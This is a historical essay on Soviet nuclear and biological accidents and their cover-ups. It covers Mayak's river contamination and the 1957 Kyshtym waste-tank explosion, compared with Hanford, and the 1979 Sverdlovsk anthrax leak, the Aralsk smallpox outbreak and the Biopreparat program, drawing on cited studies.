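Mayak eventually built tanks for the waste it had been pouring into a river, but one of them exploded. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) describes three major contaminations at Mayak. The table combines its figures with those of other studies.

| Event | Radioactivity released (curies) | People in the affected area | People moved |
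|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping in the Techa River, 1949 to 1956 | about 2.7 million | about 30,000 | 7,500, from 1953 to 1961 |
| Tank explosion, September 1957 | 20 million, of which 2 million left the site | 270,000 | 10,200 to 12,800, from October 1957 to 1959 |
| Dust from Lake Karachay, spring 1967 | 600 to 5,400 | 41,500 | none reported |

### The Techa River

*An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a Los Alamos report, estimated that the Techa carries about a thousandth as much water as the Columbia does at Hanford. The Techa therefore diluted Mayak's waste very little. Downstream, 23,500 people lived in 41 villages in 1950. They drank the river's water, ate its fish and grazed cows on its floodplain.

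About 98 percent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the worst dumping came after Mayak had met its most urgent deadline. Hanford also released most of its iodine after the wartime emergency was over. But the Soviet Union was still far behind the United States, and Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that after the first success Moscow demanded more bombs in less time.

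Strontium-90 was one of the most harmful substances in the water. Like calcium, it collects in bone, where it irradiates the marrow for years. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs doses for 48,036 people who lived along the river or under the fallout from the 1957 explosion. The average dose to the marrow was 0.21 gray, about seven times the dose to the stomach.

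Officials acted too late to prevent most of the villagers' exposure. They banned the use of river water at Metlino, a village 7 kilometres downstream, in August 1951, about 20 months after the heaviest dumping began, and didn't move the residents until 1956. The other villages got wells in 1953 and 1954. Shishkina and colleagues estimate that 95 percent of the villagers' strontium intake occurred between 1950 and 1953, so the evacuations mostly moved people who had already taken in the strontium.

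Secrecy only partly explains the delay. Officials could ban the use of river water without revealing what the factory upstream made, and they eventually did. They could also have dug the wells in 1949. But villagers who didn't know the water was dangerous had no reason to demand wells.

### How the tank exploded

In 1953 Mayak built a group of underground steel tanks for its most radioactive liquid. Each held about 300 cubic metres. Fission products give off heat as they decay, so the tanks needed a constant supply of cooling water.

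The waste also contained the ingredients of an explosive. Mayak's workers dissolved irradiated uranium in nitric acid, which left nitrates in the liquid, and used acetate to separate the uranium from the solution. Acetates burn, and hot nitrates supply oxygen that lets them burn without air. The mixture was stable while wet and cool. In tank 14 the cooling failed, the water evaporated, and the dry salts heated to 330–350 °C. They exploded on the afternoon of September 29, 1957, and threw off the tank's 160-ton concrete lid.

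Accounts differ on why nobody restored the cooling. *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013) gives Mayak's own version, in which the instruments that measured the temperature and water level failed before the cooling water stopped, so the operators had no readings to warn them.

*Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) gives a more damning account. The tank's heat exchanger developed a fault in 1956, and its design made repair impossible. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, so the plant left the tank uncooled for over a year. A spark from a faulty instrument then set off the salts.

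If the second account is right, Mayak made the mistake that Ord feared at Los Alamos. Insiders produced a reassuring calculation that spared the program some trouble, and apparently nobody independent checked it. The error was also easier to find than one at Los Alamos would have been, since a working thermometer in the tank would have shown it months before the explosion.

Kabakchi and colleagues tested the chemistry by heating tiny samples of sodium acetate and sodium nitrate. The most energetic mixture released 620 kilojoules per kilogram. They assumed that the tank held 30 tonnes of dried salts, and counted a kilogram of TNT as 4,520 kilojoules, which gives

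30,000 kg × 620 ÷ 4,520 ≈ 4,100 kg of TNT

By their formula, an explosion of that size would throw material about 1.1 kilometres high, close to the estimated cloud height of one kilometre. Other estimates of the explosion's size range from 5 to 100 tonnes of TNT. The most energetic mixture began to react strongly only at 385 °C. The tank was probably somewhat cooler than that, which makes it more plausible that a spark set off the explosion. But Batorshin and Mokrov cite later experiments in which similar salts ignited at 340 °C without a spark.

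### Fallout and evacuation

About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell within 5 kilometres of the tank. The wind carried the rest north-northeast, and within half a day it had left a trace about 300 kilometres long and 30 to 50 kilometres wide. Two-thirds of this material was cerium-144 and its decay product, which lose half their radioactivity in about nine months. Strontium-90 made up a few percent, but it has a half-life of about 29 years, so officials used strontium levels to decide which areas people could stay in.

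Mayak had no plan for such an accident. Its leaders were away that day, and callers eventually found them at the circus in Moscow, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Kyshtym Explosion*. The authorities sent soldiers to clean up and left prisoners in barracks near the blast. Some cleanup workers received as much as 1.2 sieverts during 1957 and 1958, when the limit for workers was 0.15 a year. (A sievert is a gray adjusted for how harmful the type of radiation is.)

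Around 1,100 people in the three nearest villages left within two weeks of the explosion. Another 2,280 left after about eight months, and some 8,300 more left after 11 to 22 months. Batorshin and Mokrov call the evacuation timely. That is fair for the first group, at least compared with the years of delay on the Techa, but not for the last. The delay is partly excusable because the people who waited lived in less contaminated places. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts external doses at 0.65 to 1.3 grays in the first villages to leave and 0.05 to 0.27 grays in those that left after about eight months.

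Food was harder to control. Officials set no limits on radioactivity in food until May 1958, and over two years they confiscated only 2 to 3 percent of the area's annual supplies. The region's only laboratory that could test food for radioactivity was inside Mayak.

### Lake Karachay

From the early 1950s Mayak also sent liquid waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake on its site. The lake partly dried out in 1967, and between April 10 and May 15 the wind blew radioactive sediment up to 75 kilometres away.

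Standring and colleagues put the release at about 600 curies, while *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts it at about 5,400. The higher figure fits the ground measurements better. Even at the lowest caesium level that Standring and colleagues report for the affected 1,800 square kilometres, the area would have held about 535 curies, and parts of it had almost 20 times that level. Some popular accounts give 5 million curies, which looks like a thousandfold unit error.

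The 4,800 people living closest to Lake Karachay received an average external dose of only 13 millisieverts. Mayak spent the next four years filling in the shallows but kept using the lake. In 1994, when the contamination was public knowledge and the Soviet Union no longer existed, Mayak put about 1.35 million curies into Karachay, half as much as it had put into the Techa in total.

### What the radiation did to people

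Mayak's workers received much higher doses than most people living nearby. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, published in March 2026, covers 22,377 workers with an average gamma-ray dose of 0.43 gray. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*, a typical worker received at least 0.2 gray a year until 1953. In recent decades, the average has been at most 0.005 gray a year.

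By Rabl's count, 17,245 workers received overdoses between 1948 and 1958. Many researchers attribute the early doses partly to ignorance about radiation. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because Mayak measured each worker's external exposure from the start and its managers could see the high readings while the work was going on. In contrast, Mayak did not systematically test workers' urine for plutonium until the early 1970s, and they had no respirators to protect them from plutonium dust during the worst years, as *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence* explains.

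Researchers usually express the cancer risk as the excess relative risk per gray. A value of 0.5 means that a dose of one gray raises the cancer rate by 50 percent. *Radiation dose rate effects* collects the main results:

| Group | Outcome | Excess relative risk per gray | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak workers | Deaths from solid cancers, except lung, liver and bone | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
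| Techa residents | Deaths from solid cancers | 0.6 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
| Techa residents | New cases of solid cancer | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

At the workers' average dose, the first row implies that radiation raised deaths from those cancers by about 7 percent. That row excludes the organs that plutonium damages most. *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* reports 895 lung cancer deaths among 25,757 workers, but many of those who died had smoked, and researchers have plutonium measurements for only about 40 percent of the workers who might have inhaled it.

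Doses on the Techa were lower. Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, estimated an average stomach dose of 0.04 gray for almost 10,000 women there. At that dose, the last row of the table implies about 3 percent more cancers, with a confidence interval from almost none to 6 percent. Individual doses are also uncertain. Even for soft tissue, one person's true dose could easily be twice or half the estimate.

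The essay *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a long-term study of about 21,400 people exposed to fallout from the 1957 explosion. The study attributed 27 of their 1,426 solid cancers to radiation. In the groups with the highest doses, the share was above 17 percent. Over the first 30 years, leukaemia deaths were no more common in the contaminated area than outside it.

These results don't support the early reports that the explosion killed hundreds of people outright, but they show harm to workers and riverside villagers. The Hanford thyroid study could not detect any harm. The US Department of Energy had funded the Southern Urals research since 1994 but withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that many results have yet to appear.

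### Silence, rumour and disbelief

After the explosion, the local press suggested that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights. Officials told farmers to slaughter their animals, bury their crops and leave, then demolished the villages. They gave no reason. Most people guessed that something had happened at Mayak, but they did not know which fields were safe. The silence clearly weakened protection here, as some people went on grazing animals and cutting hay inside the closed zone, partly because they had no clean land and partly because nobody had told them where the contamination was.

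Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, brought the accident to wide attention in the West in November 1976 with *Two decades of dissidence*, a *New Scientist* article about Soviet scientists who opposed their government. The article mentioned an explosion of buried nuclear waste in the Urals, which Medvedev had assumed Western experts already knew about. He mistakenly wrote that it happened in 1958, that nuclear reactions in the waste caused it and that hundreds died. He also wrote that nuclear scientists had often warned about the waste and been ignored. If true, that would be strong evidence of recklessness, but it needs better support than an article with these errors.

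Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination". Medvedev wrote a book in reply, and Patterson (1979) describes its evidence in a review. Soviet ecologists had published papers on radioactive lakes, soil and animals that didn't name the place and presented the contamination as experimental. Medvedev pointed out that no scientist would contaminate such large areas for an experiment. He worked out the location partly from the species in the papers.

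Four Los Alamos scientists, including the laboratory's former director, Harold Agnew, argued in *Science* in 1979 that an explosion was "most improbable" because engineers could predict the heat from the waste and design reliable cooling. Soran and Stillman, also at Los Alamos, reached a similar conclusion three years later. They blamed years of careless dumping and acid rain for the damage, though they allowed that a dried-out waste pond might have exploded. As *Soviet nuclear disasters* points out, the sceptics had shown only that competent managers could prevent such an accident, and had assumed that Mayak's managers did so.

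Other American scientists reached a more accurate conclusion from the same public evidence. By 1980, a team at Oak Ridge had concluded that overheated waste probably exploded after a cooling failure, in a reaction between nitrates and organic material. Kabakchi and colleagues later confirmed that the Western reconstructions were broadly right.

The CIA had heard rumours of the accident by May 1958. In an agency report from that month, quoted on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, Soviet visitors to the Brussels World's Fair described an accidental atomic explosion in the Chelyabinsk region. The agency released some of its file in 1977. Rabl argues that the CIA clearly understood the accident by 1960 and hid it to protect the American nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford.

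The agency's own records support only part of this. In the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memo to the director, officials advised against publishing an account because they worried about being drawn into the American debate over nuclear power and waste storage. Rabl is therefore probably right that politics mattered. But the officials also called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", and since the memo was secret, they had little reason to feign disbelief. They seem to have had good evidence that something had happened near Kyshtym but a poor understanding of what it was.

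The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in June 1989. Deseret News' *USSR admits 57 N-blast at weapons plant* reports the official reason for 32 years of silence, that the accident had happened at a defence factory. The announcement was still misleading. It described the evacuation of more than 10,000 people as urgent, although most of them had waited at least eight months.

By keeping the accident secret, the Soviet Union withheld a useful engineering lesson from other sites that stored nuclear waste, including Hanford, which also had underground tanks. American specialists were still arguing in 1982 over whether such an explosion had occurred. The CIA's silence probably did less harm. Its early reports gave the wrong date and didn't correctly explain the accident, and the Soviet papers that let outsiders reconstruct it began to appear only in the late 1960s. An earlier hint from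 the CIA might have brought the Oak Ridge analysis forward by several years, but probably not by two decades.

### Mayak beside Hanford

Both plants were state-owned, operated in secret, and made plutonium for bombs by much the same process. The technical similarity was partly deliberate, since Soviet engineers had the US government's published 1945 account of the bomb project as well as information from spies.

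| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| First large reactor started | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| River flow (cubic feet per second) | about 121,000 | about 95 to 130 |
| Most radioactive liquid waste | Tanks | Techa River, then tanks and Lake Karachay |
| Releases to the river | 13,300 curies a day by 1959, mostly short-lived | 2.7 million curies in total, including long-lived strontium and caesium |
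| Best-known release to the air | 740,000 curies of iodine-131, from 1944 to 1972 | 2 million curies beyond the site in 1957 |
| Residents moved | Before construction, to clear the site | About 18,000 to 20,000, after contamination |
| Worker doses | Much lower | 0.43 gray on average |
| Public disclosure | 1986, about 41 years after the peak | 1989 for the explosion, early 1990s for the Techa |

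Worker doses are a fairer way to compare Mayak with Hanford than total curies released, because doses don't depend on the size of a river. At its 1959 rate, Hanford put more radioactivity into the Columbia in a year than Mayak put into the Techa altogether, but most of Hanford's decayed quickly, and the Columbia diluted it about a thousand times more than the Techa diluted Mayak's. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* describes the doses to Mayak workers as substantially larger than those at Hanford, and larger on average than those of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors whom researchers have followed.

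Secrecy and state ownership can't explain this gap, because both plants had them. One likely reason is the Soviet political system, whose managers used prisoners for construction, answered to Stalin and had little to fear from the people they harmed. Another is haste, since the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with a country that already had the bomb, while the Americans were racing a German project that had largely stalled. We can't separate these two explanations by comparing the plants, because Mayak had both the harsher government and the stronger reason to hurry.

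Some of the difference between Hanford and Mayak had other causes. The Army had chosen Hanford for its large, cold river, and the acetate that fed the Mayak explosion came from the chemical process the Soviet engineers used.

Mayak's engineers learned mostly production methods from Hanford, the earlier American plutonium plant, though its experience might also have helped them make Mayak safer. The American government had published the general method for making plutonium but kept what it knew about contamination secret. In 1948 the Defense Department objected even to a pamphlet on how Hanford cut its emissions. Stalin's managers probably would not have slowed down to use such advice, but secrecy between the rivals made it harder for them to use.

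The two governments differed much less in how long they hid the danger, since each kept its worst routine releases secret from the public for about 40 years. Americans could eventually press for documents and sue, which mattered a great deal after 1986 but had not exposed the iodine releases any sooner. Both plants also improved their precautions long before disclosure. Mayak had almost stopped dumping in the Techa by the end of 1951, and its workers' doses fell after 1953.

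The tank explosion is harder to blame on an emergency. By 1957 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, and Mayak had been running for nine years. If Kabakchi and colleagues are right, Mayak's managers had more than a year to reconsider one bad calculation. They would have needed only to cool the tank or move its contents, not to stop production.

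## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and Biopreparat

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores drifted from a military microbiology institute over the southern end of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects sheep, cattle and other grazing animals. The bacteria form spores that can survive for decades. People usually catch anthrax from infected animals through the skin, and less often by eating infected meat or inhaling spores. They don't catch it from each other.

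The institute stood inside a base called Compound 19 and belonged to the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program, never ran it, though popular accounts sometimes say it did. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the ministry took over an infantry school in the city and that the first scientists started work there in 1949.

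Soviet leaders had once been more careful about where they put such facilities. In 1937 a plague researcher named Abram Berlin unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow to report on a vaccine, and infected two other people. All three died. The Kremlin then moved Berlin's institute to an island about 350 kilometres from the capital.

### Tracing the plume

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the team worked instead from gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using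 to compensate families. From these sources the team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

Most of the patients lived and worked in the south of the city, but a few did neither. Five of them had attended reserve training at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes started at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, April 2, and the men went home every evening. If they inhaled the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime that week.

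The researchers then mapped the 66 patients, including some survivors, whose homes and workplaces they knew. They placed each person where they had probably been during working hours that week: day workers at work, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres south-southeast from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the other six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them there.

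Moving the three to their homes was a little generous, but contaminated meat could hardly explain even 57 out of 66, because people who ate bad meat would have fallen ill wherever they worked.

The date of the leak comes from wind readings taken every three hours at the city's airport. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first known illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind in that direction.

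Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant of which, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from the compound. The researchers calculated that exposure in Abramovo was less than a tenth of that at a city ceramics factory where 18 of the patients worked. About 2 percent of the village's sheep died or had to be slaughtered, but no people there fell ill, probably because sheep are more susceptible.

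It is still not known why none of the 77 patients was younger than 24, although children must have lived under the plume. Meselson and colleagues suggest that older people may be more susceptible, since Russian outbreaks of inhaled anthrax early in the twentieth century also did not affect the young.

### How much escaped, and why

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. The range is wide because experiments on monkeys gave different results for how easily inhaled spores cause disease. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that American intelligence analysts thought pounds must have escaped. William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons for the US Army for over 30 years, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the low figure.

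The dispute over the amount released mattered because a very small release could have come from vaccine research, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows. But a weapons factory can leak a gram as easily as a vaccine laboratory can, so the amount is poor evidence of what the compound was for. The testimony of former weapons scientists is better evidence. Zilinskas interviewed many of them and concludes that the institute's main job was to mass-produce disease agents for weapons.

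The usual explanation of the accident is that a maintenance worker removed a clogged air filter and nobody replaced it in time. This explanation is based on testimony that no official record has confirmed. The best-known version comes from Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, who worked for a different organization and was not there. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, Alibek said the technician left a note about the missing filter. He dated the accident to March 30, which fits neither the wind nor the reservists' timetable.

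In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues analysed DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Only about 1 percent of the DNA they read belonged to the anthrax bacterium, but it was enough to reconstruct nearly the whole genome. The strain looked natural and was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain, with no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance.

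General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defence ministry denied the leak in a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce. He said that foreign experts had found four different strains, which would be odd if the spores had come from a single leak. Sahl and colleagues saw no mixture of strains in the two victims they studied, though other victims could have differed. Yevstigneyev also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19.

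### The tainted-meat story

Rumours reached the West in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported thousands of deaths. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS replied that people had eaten bad meat. This was a good cover story because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution, animals had died in the spring of 1979, and vets had reported those deaths before doctors reported any human ones.

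The tainted-meat story also seemed more plausible because experts thought inhaled anthrax took two to six days to appear, and people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. American analysts therefore assumed that spores had leaked and that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. They were right about the leak, but the later victims had also inhaled spores. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before causing illness.

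The CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence, and he had doubts. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge Meselson had helped discredit.

In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented data on 96 cases and 64 deaths at meetings that Meselson had arranged in the United States. They attributed 79 of the cases to eating meat. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

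He and his colleagues had never considered the matter settled, and they kept asking to visit. Until they could, they were reviewing figures that the Soviet government had chosen. The death toll it gave was nearly right, but it had lied about the cause, and outsiders could check the cause only by finding out where the victims had been.

The story began to lose credibility inside Russia in 1990, when doctors from Sverdlovsk told reporters that they doubted it. The pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg had kept notes and tissue from the autopsies they performed in 1979. In March 1993, they and two colleagues published results showing that the victims had inhaled the spores (Meselson, 1993, *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*).

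By then Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had already told President George Bush privately, in February 1992, that the outbreak had come from an accident at a weapons installation. In May he had said publicly that the KGB "admitted that our military development was the cause". Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. By his account, he had gone to the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, who told the defence minister to scrap the facility. Yeltsin believed that this had happened, but the laboratories had moved to another region.

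Yeltsin had a reason to say that others had deceived him, so his account calls for some caution. Zilinskas agrees, however, that production moved, in this case to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. That plant did belong to Biopreparat, which may be why people confuse the two organizations. The move put the work far from any large city, as the Kremlin had done in 1937 in response to the plague deaths. It also let the Soviet Union keep breaking the treaty.

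### Did the secrecy cost lives?

Meselson and colleagues published a case list that lets readers compare the deaths with the official response. The last column counts deaths up to and including each date, excluding four victims whose date of death is unknown.

| Date in 1979 | Event | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Spores escape | 0 |
| April 4 | First victim known to fall ill | 0 |
| About April 10 | A regional commission takes over the response | 14 |
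| April 11 | Laboratory tests confirm anthrax in people | 21 |
| April 12 | One hospital begins taking most suspected cases | 25 |
| About April 15 | Voluntary vaccination begins | 37 |
| May 16 | Last recorded death | 62 |

The silence probably did the most harm in the first nine days, when doctors were treating a disease they had not identified. They sent patients to the nearest hospital, and those who died typically did so within a day or two of admission. Vets were slightly ahead of the doctors. A laboratory received the first animal samples on April 6, and by April 10 vets were immunizing the sheep at Abramovo.

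Researchers know when symptoms began for 50 of the people who died. Of these, 39 fell ill on April 9 or later, at least a week after the leak. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in people who have inhaled spores but have no symptoms yet. If officers at the compound had warned the city on April 3, doctors could have started giving antibiotics before anyone was known to be ill.

About 7,000 people lived in the area the cloud affected most, and others worked in several factories there. Treating them all would have been a big job, partly because some would have needed the drugs for more than a month. But the city later vaccinated around 47,000 people, so it could probably have managed.

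After April 11 the doctors knew the disease was anthrax but still wrongly believed that people had caught it from meat. Medical teams therefore gave antibiotics to patients' families, disinfected their kitchens and took samples of meat. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, which officials confiscated at checkpoints and burned. But the people in danger were those who had been downwind on April 2, and a patient's workmates were more likely to be among them than relatives who lived across the city. Of the 50 victims, 27 fell ill on April 12 or later.

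Some people in Sverdlovsk therefore probably died because of the secrecy, though nobody can say how many. Antibiotics would not have saved everyone. The compound's staff may not have noticed the leak at once, although if the filter story is true, whoever put the filter back would have known about it.

Someone in authority seems to have suspected the truth during the outbreak, because the precautions were strange ones to take against bad meat. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the affected district, workers asphalted unpaved streets, and clinics offered the vaccine to healthy adults there. The commission that directed these measures included General Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet deputy minister of health. According to Zilinskas, Burgasov had earlier helped run the military's defences against biological weapons. He later co-wrote a paper supporting the meat story.

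The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020) claims that the washing stirred up spores and spread them further. Meselson and colleagues think this infected few people, if any, because settled spores don't easily become airborne again and new fatal cases fell steadily from week to week.

### Smallpox at Aralsk

Soviet officials had covered up a similar outbreak before any treaty banned their biological weapons program. In July 1971 the research ship *Lev Berg* left Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, to study why the sea was deteriorating. The Soviet military tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the same sea. A young fisheries scientist on board came down with a fever on August 6 and went home to Aralsk, where her nine-year-old brother fell ill three weeks later. Both had smallpox, which had not occurred in the Soviet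 Union for ten years.

*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes a translation of the secret medical report on the outbreak, which records ten cases and three deaths. The three who died, a 23-year-old woman and two babies, had not been vaccinated against smallpox. Zilinskas's later history dates the outbreak to 1972 and gives five deaths, but the medical report is better evidence because the officials who contained the outbreak wrote it.

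Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test probably caused the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk. Afghanistan still had smallpox, but nobody reported cases in the Soviet republics between it and Aralsk. Burgasov, the general who later dealt with Sverdlovsk, gave a Moscow newspaper a fuller account in 2001, which RFE/RL (2002) quotes. He said the ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island during a test, although ships were supposed to stay at least 40 away. He also said that when he told Andropov what had happened, Andropov "ordered me not to say another word about it".

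Burgasov was in a position to know, but he spoke 30 years later, and nobody has published records of a test. A test is still the most likely explanation, but it has not been proved.

Secrecy probably led to deaths here too. The first doctor treated the scientist's fever with antibiotics and aspirin, and another mistook her brother's rash for hives. No one in Aralsk recognized smallpox for about six weeks. All three people who died fell ill on September 10 or later, so a warning in August would have left time to vaccinate the adult and keep the babies away from infection. It is not clear that anyone at the test site could have given such a warning, since Burgasov said he first heard of the problem when people in Aralsk began dying.

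Once the health authorities recognized smallpox, they vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds, and stopped almost all transport in and out of the city. But they did not tell the World Health Organization, although international rules required it, so other countries had no warning. The outbreak killed three people, but whoever approved tests with smallpox risked many more lives, because the disease spreads from person to person and killed about a third of those who caught it.

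In 1971 international law banned using biological weapons but not developing them, so officials who kept quiet about Aralsk were not hiding a crime. Soviet authorities also often concealed natural epidemics because they found them embarrassing. This habit, rather than secret weapons work, may explain some of the silence about Aralsk and perhaps about Sverdlovsk.

### Biopreparat

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to expand their biological weapons program. According to Zilinskas, the men who persuaded them were Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the country's ruling committee), and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological program at the Ministry of Defence.

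Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists who knew about his role said he had little interest in weapons and wanted money and influence.

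In the late 1960s, Smirnov had to contend with some officers who thought biological weapons were useless compared with nuclear ones, and the military command considered ending the program. People inside the ministry did therefore challenge the program once, but over its usefulness, not its safety.

Biopreparat was the largest result of the two men's efforts. The Soviet drug industry was a plausible cover because it used much of the same equipment and many of the same skills. Biopreparat eventually included about 40 sites. Some of its staff did real pharmaceutical work, but Smirnov's directorate was in charge of its weapons research. The military kept its own three institutes separate, and Zilinskas's table of the main facilities of the 1980s lists them under the Ministry of Defence, apart from Biopreparat's laboratories.

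The treaty made the program more secret than the nuclear one. Work on it required a special clearance that few civilian officials or military officers had when the program began. Even Biopreparat's managers could not learn what the generals planned to do with their results. In the early 1990s, researchers interviewed former Soviet strategists about military planning and published two volumes that do not contain the word "biological".

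This made outside review almost impossible. The scientists who could recognize a dangerous experiment didn't know enough about the whole program to question it, and most of the officials who could have stopped it didn't know about it. Politburo members generally left military matters to the generals. A Biopreparat director with a safety problem couldn't consult a specialist from another ministry, as a nuclear plant manager could, without revealing a treaty violation. The treaty also provided no inspectors.

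The best-known accident inside Biopreparat happened at Vector, its virus laboratory in Siberia. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who headed Vector's virus culture division, stuck himself with a needle containing Marburg virus. The virus causes a severe fever with bleeding, and there was no vaccine or effective treatment. Ustinov died on April 30. Tucker and Zilinskas learned about the case from a Soviet weapons scientist who asked not to be named.

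Needle accidents happen in open laboratories too, so Ustinov's death does not by itself show that Vector was reckless. His colleagues presumably knew how he had died, but secrecy kept other scientists who worked with Marburg virus from learning from the case. A second Vector researcher caught the same strain about two years later and survived. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian doctors published a report on a laboratory infection with Marburg.

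### The defectors

American intelligence had no firm evidence of a Soviet offensive program in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, according to Tucker and Zilinskas. That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described what the organization did.

Internal Kremlin documents cited in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the Soviet foreign ministry circulated a cautious proposal to 15 people in January 1990. The ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict everything the country had said. The foreign ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

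In May the American and British ambassadors formally protested. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked for an explanation, and the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent him a very selective one. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. It is not clear how much Gorbachev already knew. But even as he tried to make his government more open, he could not rely on the people who ran the program for an honest answer.

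Alibek, a former first deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992, and much of what the public believes about the program comes from him. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) is the fullest independent check on his account. It draws on interviews with other Biopreparat scientists, memoirs and Russian journalism. Zilinskas's shorter account relies largely on this book. The table compares some of Alibek's claims with other evidence.

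| Subject | Alibek | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of Compound 19 | Producing anthrax for weapons | Zilinskas agrees |
| Date of the leak | March 30 | April 2, from Meselson and colleagues |
| Deaths | About 105 | 66, from Meselson and colleagues; at least 85, from Tucker and Zilinskas |
| First work after 1928 | Secret police, on typhus | Zilinskas prefers an account of an army laboratory that began with anthrax and botulinum toxin |

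Alibek seems reliable about the organization he helped to run. His details are weaker when he repeats what others told him, as with Sverdlovsk, or describes events before he was born. He says he was told that 105 people died, a figure that The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* repeats. That figure could be right only if Meselson's team missed more than a third of the dead, which seems unlikely because the gravestones, autopsies and hospital lists closely matched the government's list.

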